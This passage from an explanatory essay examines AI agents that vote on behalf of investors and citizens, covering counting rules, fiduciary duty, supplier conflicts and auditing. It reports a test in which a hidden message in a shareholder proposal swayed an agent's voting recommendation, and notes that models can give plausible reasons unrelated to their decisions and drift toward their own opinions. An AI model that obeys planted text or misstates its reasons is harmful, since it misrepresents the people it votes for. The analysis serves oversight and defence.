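The paper leaves open whether the fund should round each probability to a "yes" or "no" before adding them up, and whether it should split its votes or cast them all with the majority. These choices can decide the outcome. Suppose Alice owns 60 per cent of a small fund and Bob owns 40 per cent. The model estimates a 0.6 chance that Alice supports a proposal and a 0.1 chance that Bob does. Without rounding, support is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 40 per cent, so a fund that follows the majority votes against. With rounding, Alice counts as a "yes" and Bob as a "no", so support is 60 per cent and the same fund votes in favour. A mandate would therefore have to cover the counting rule as well as the agent.

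The formula also includes every investor in the fund. If only 2 per cent of them described their preferences, the fund would have to let that small group decide for everyone or predict, without their consent, what the other 98 per cent wanted.

The paper suggests that agents keep investors in control by reporting their votes immediately, giving reasons, and letting investors correct them. The reasons would help an investor spot a misunderstanding, but a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision, so she would also need to compare the agent's votes with her instructions over time.

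Like other forms of automated representation, such agents could leave people with less understanding and less influence. The paper argues that small investors are an unusual case because they have so little influence now that agents might give them more. It also warns that many agents could make the same mistake at once, as trading programs did when they worsened the sudden stock market fall of May 2010, and says that legal responsibility for agents' votes is uncertain. The idea has not been tried. The first test would be to collect investors' real votes on existing proposals and measure how well the agents predict them. Pilots with fund managers would follow.

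### AI in real votes

Companies have begun by using AI to help those who already vote on others' behalf. On 7 January 2026, JPMorgan Chase's asset and wealth management arm announced that, for votes at US listed companies, it would use AI instead of outside proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how investors should vote. ESG Dive reported the announcement and a speech the next day by Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management. Daly welcomed AI as a way to handle large numbers of votes. But he said that models able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgement, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026).

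JPMorgan's announcement concerned where the manager gets its advice, not giving every client an agent. The manager's authority to vote comes from its existing agreements with clients. An AI adviser of this kind can work without any information about clients' views. *The AI Proxy Advisor* (2026) trains a model on how share prices reacted to past votes. For each new proposal, the model predicts how the share price will react if the proposal passes and if it fails, then recommends voting for the outcome with the higher predicted price.

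Share prices are an imperfect guide even to financial value. If a proposal would make a company 2 per cent more valuable and investors think it has a 95 per cent chance of passing, the price will have risen by 1.9 per cent before the vote, so passing it adds only about 0.1 per cent. Using this method also means deciding for investors that they want only money. That may suit many of them, but it would overrule an investor who would accept a lower return for less pollution.

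Outside the corporate world, Habermolt's agents have ranked statements for real users, but the outcomes of its debates are not binding. Albania's Diella has a role in government, but it is not anyone's proxy because no citizen instructs it.

### Whom the agent works for

A firm that supplies voting agents may have its own interest in the result. Suppose Ruth's town is voting on whether its council should stop buying software from the company that makes her agent. The company could influence her vote without making the agent lie, by choosing which interview questions it asks or setting it to consult her less often on this subject. The company may also influence her vote unintentionally, since Fulay and colleagues found that models acting as trustees drifted towards their own default opinions.

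The company that supplies an agent can also change owners. Lazar and Cuéllar describe how someone could buy the company behind an AI companion and secretly use the companion to influence a person who already trusts it. A voting agent could be misused in the same way. Ruth's mandate could lapse whenever the supplier changes owners or replaces the model, so that she has to decide again whether to trust the agent.

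One remedy is a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put another person's interests before one's own. Investment advisers have this duty to their clients, and Daly said that advisers who use AI for voting must still meet it, with systems that are transparent, consistent and open to audit. But a company doesn't generally become its customers' fiduciary by selling them an app. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed that online companies owe their users duties similar to those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company can't easily be loyal to its users if its directors must also serve shareholders who profit from the company's use of user data.

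A duty of loyalty may be easier to apply to a voting agent than to a social network, because one can compare the agent's votes with its owner's instructions. Enforcement would still be hard, because Ruth might never discover a disloyal vote, and if the vote didn't change the result, she would struggle to show that she had lost anything. A regulator or the association would need the power to investigate without waiting for her to complain.

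Another remedy is to let people control their own agents. Lazar and Cuéllar want agents that serve only their users, within the law, and that people can easily replace. They doubt that a competitive market would last without deliberate support, because large technology companies tend to buy their rivals. Switching suppliers may also achieve less than people expect. On Habermolt, agents running on other systems wrote opinions as similar to one another as agents on the platform's own system did.

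Even an agent that its owner built can end up serving someone else. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* describes an agent that its owner made to advise him on shareholder votes. He then hid a message to AI advisers in a proposal addressed to Microsoft, claiming that the proposal had wide support, and the agent changed its recommendation to a vote in favour. This was one person's test of one agent, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. There are also legal ways to try to sway an agent. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, expects companies and activist investors to adapt their arguments to the models that will read them.

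An outside auditor could look for influence that no single owner can see. The auditor could ask people whether they support a new rule for banks and a similar rule for AI companies, then have their agents vote on both. Suppose the agents wrongly oppose the rule for banks in 5 per cent of cases and the rule for AI companies in 10 per cent. If 100 people answer each question, the measured difference will typically be off by almost 4 percentage points, so the auditor could easily miss the 5-point gap. With 1,000 people per question, the typical error falls to about 1.2 points, and a 5-point gap would be hard to mistake for chance.

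The auditor would still have to work out why the agents treated the two rules differently. The supplier may have intended the difference, or the training text may have contained more arguments against regulating AI. The effect on the vote is the same for the residents either way. The auditor also has to test the version that will vote, because a supplier can replace the model the night before.
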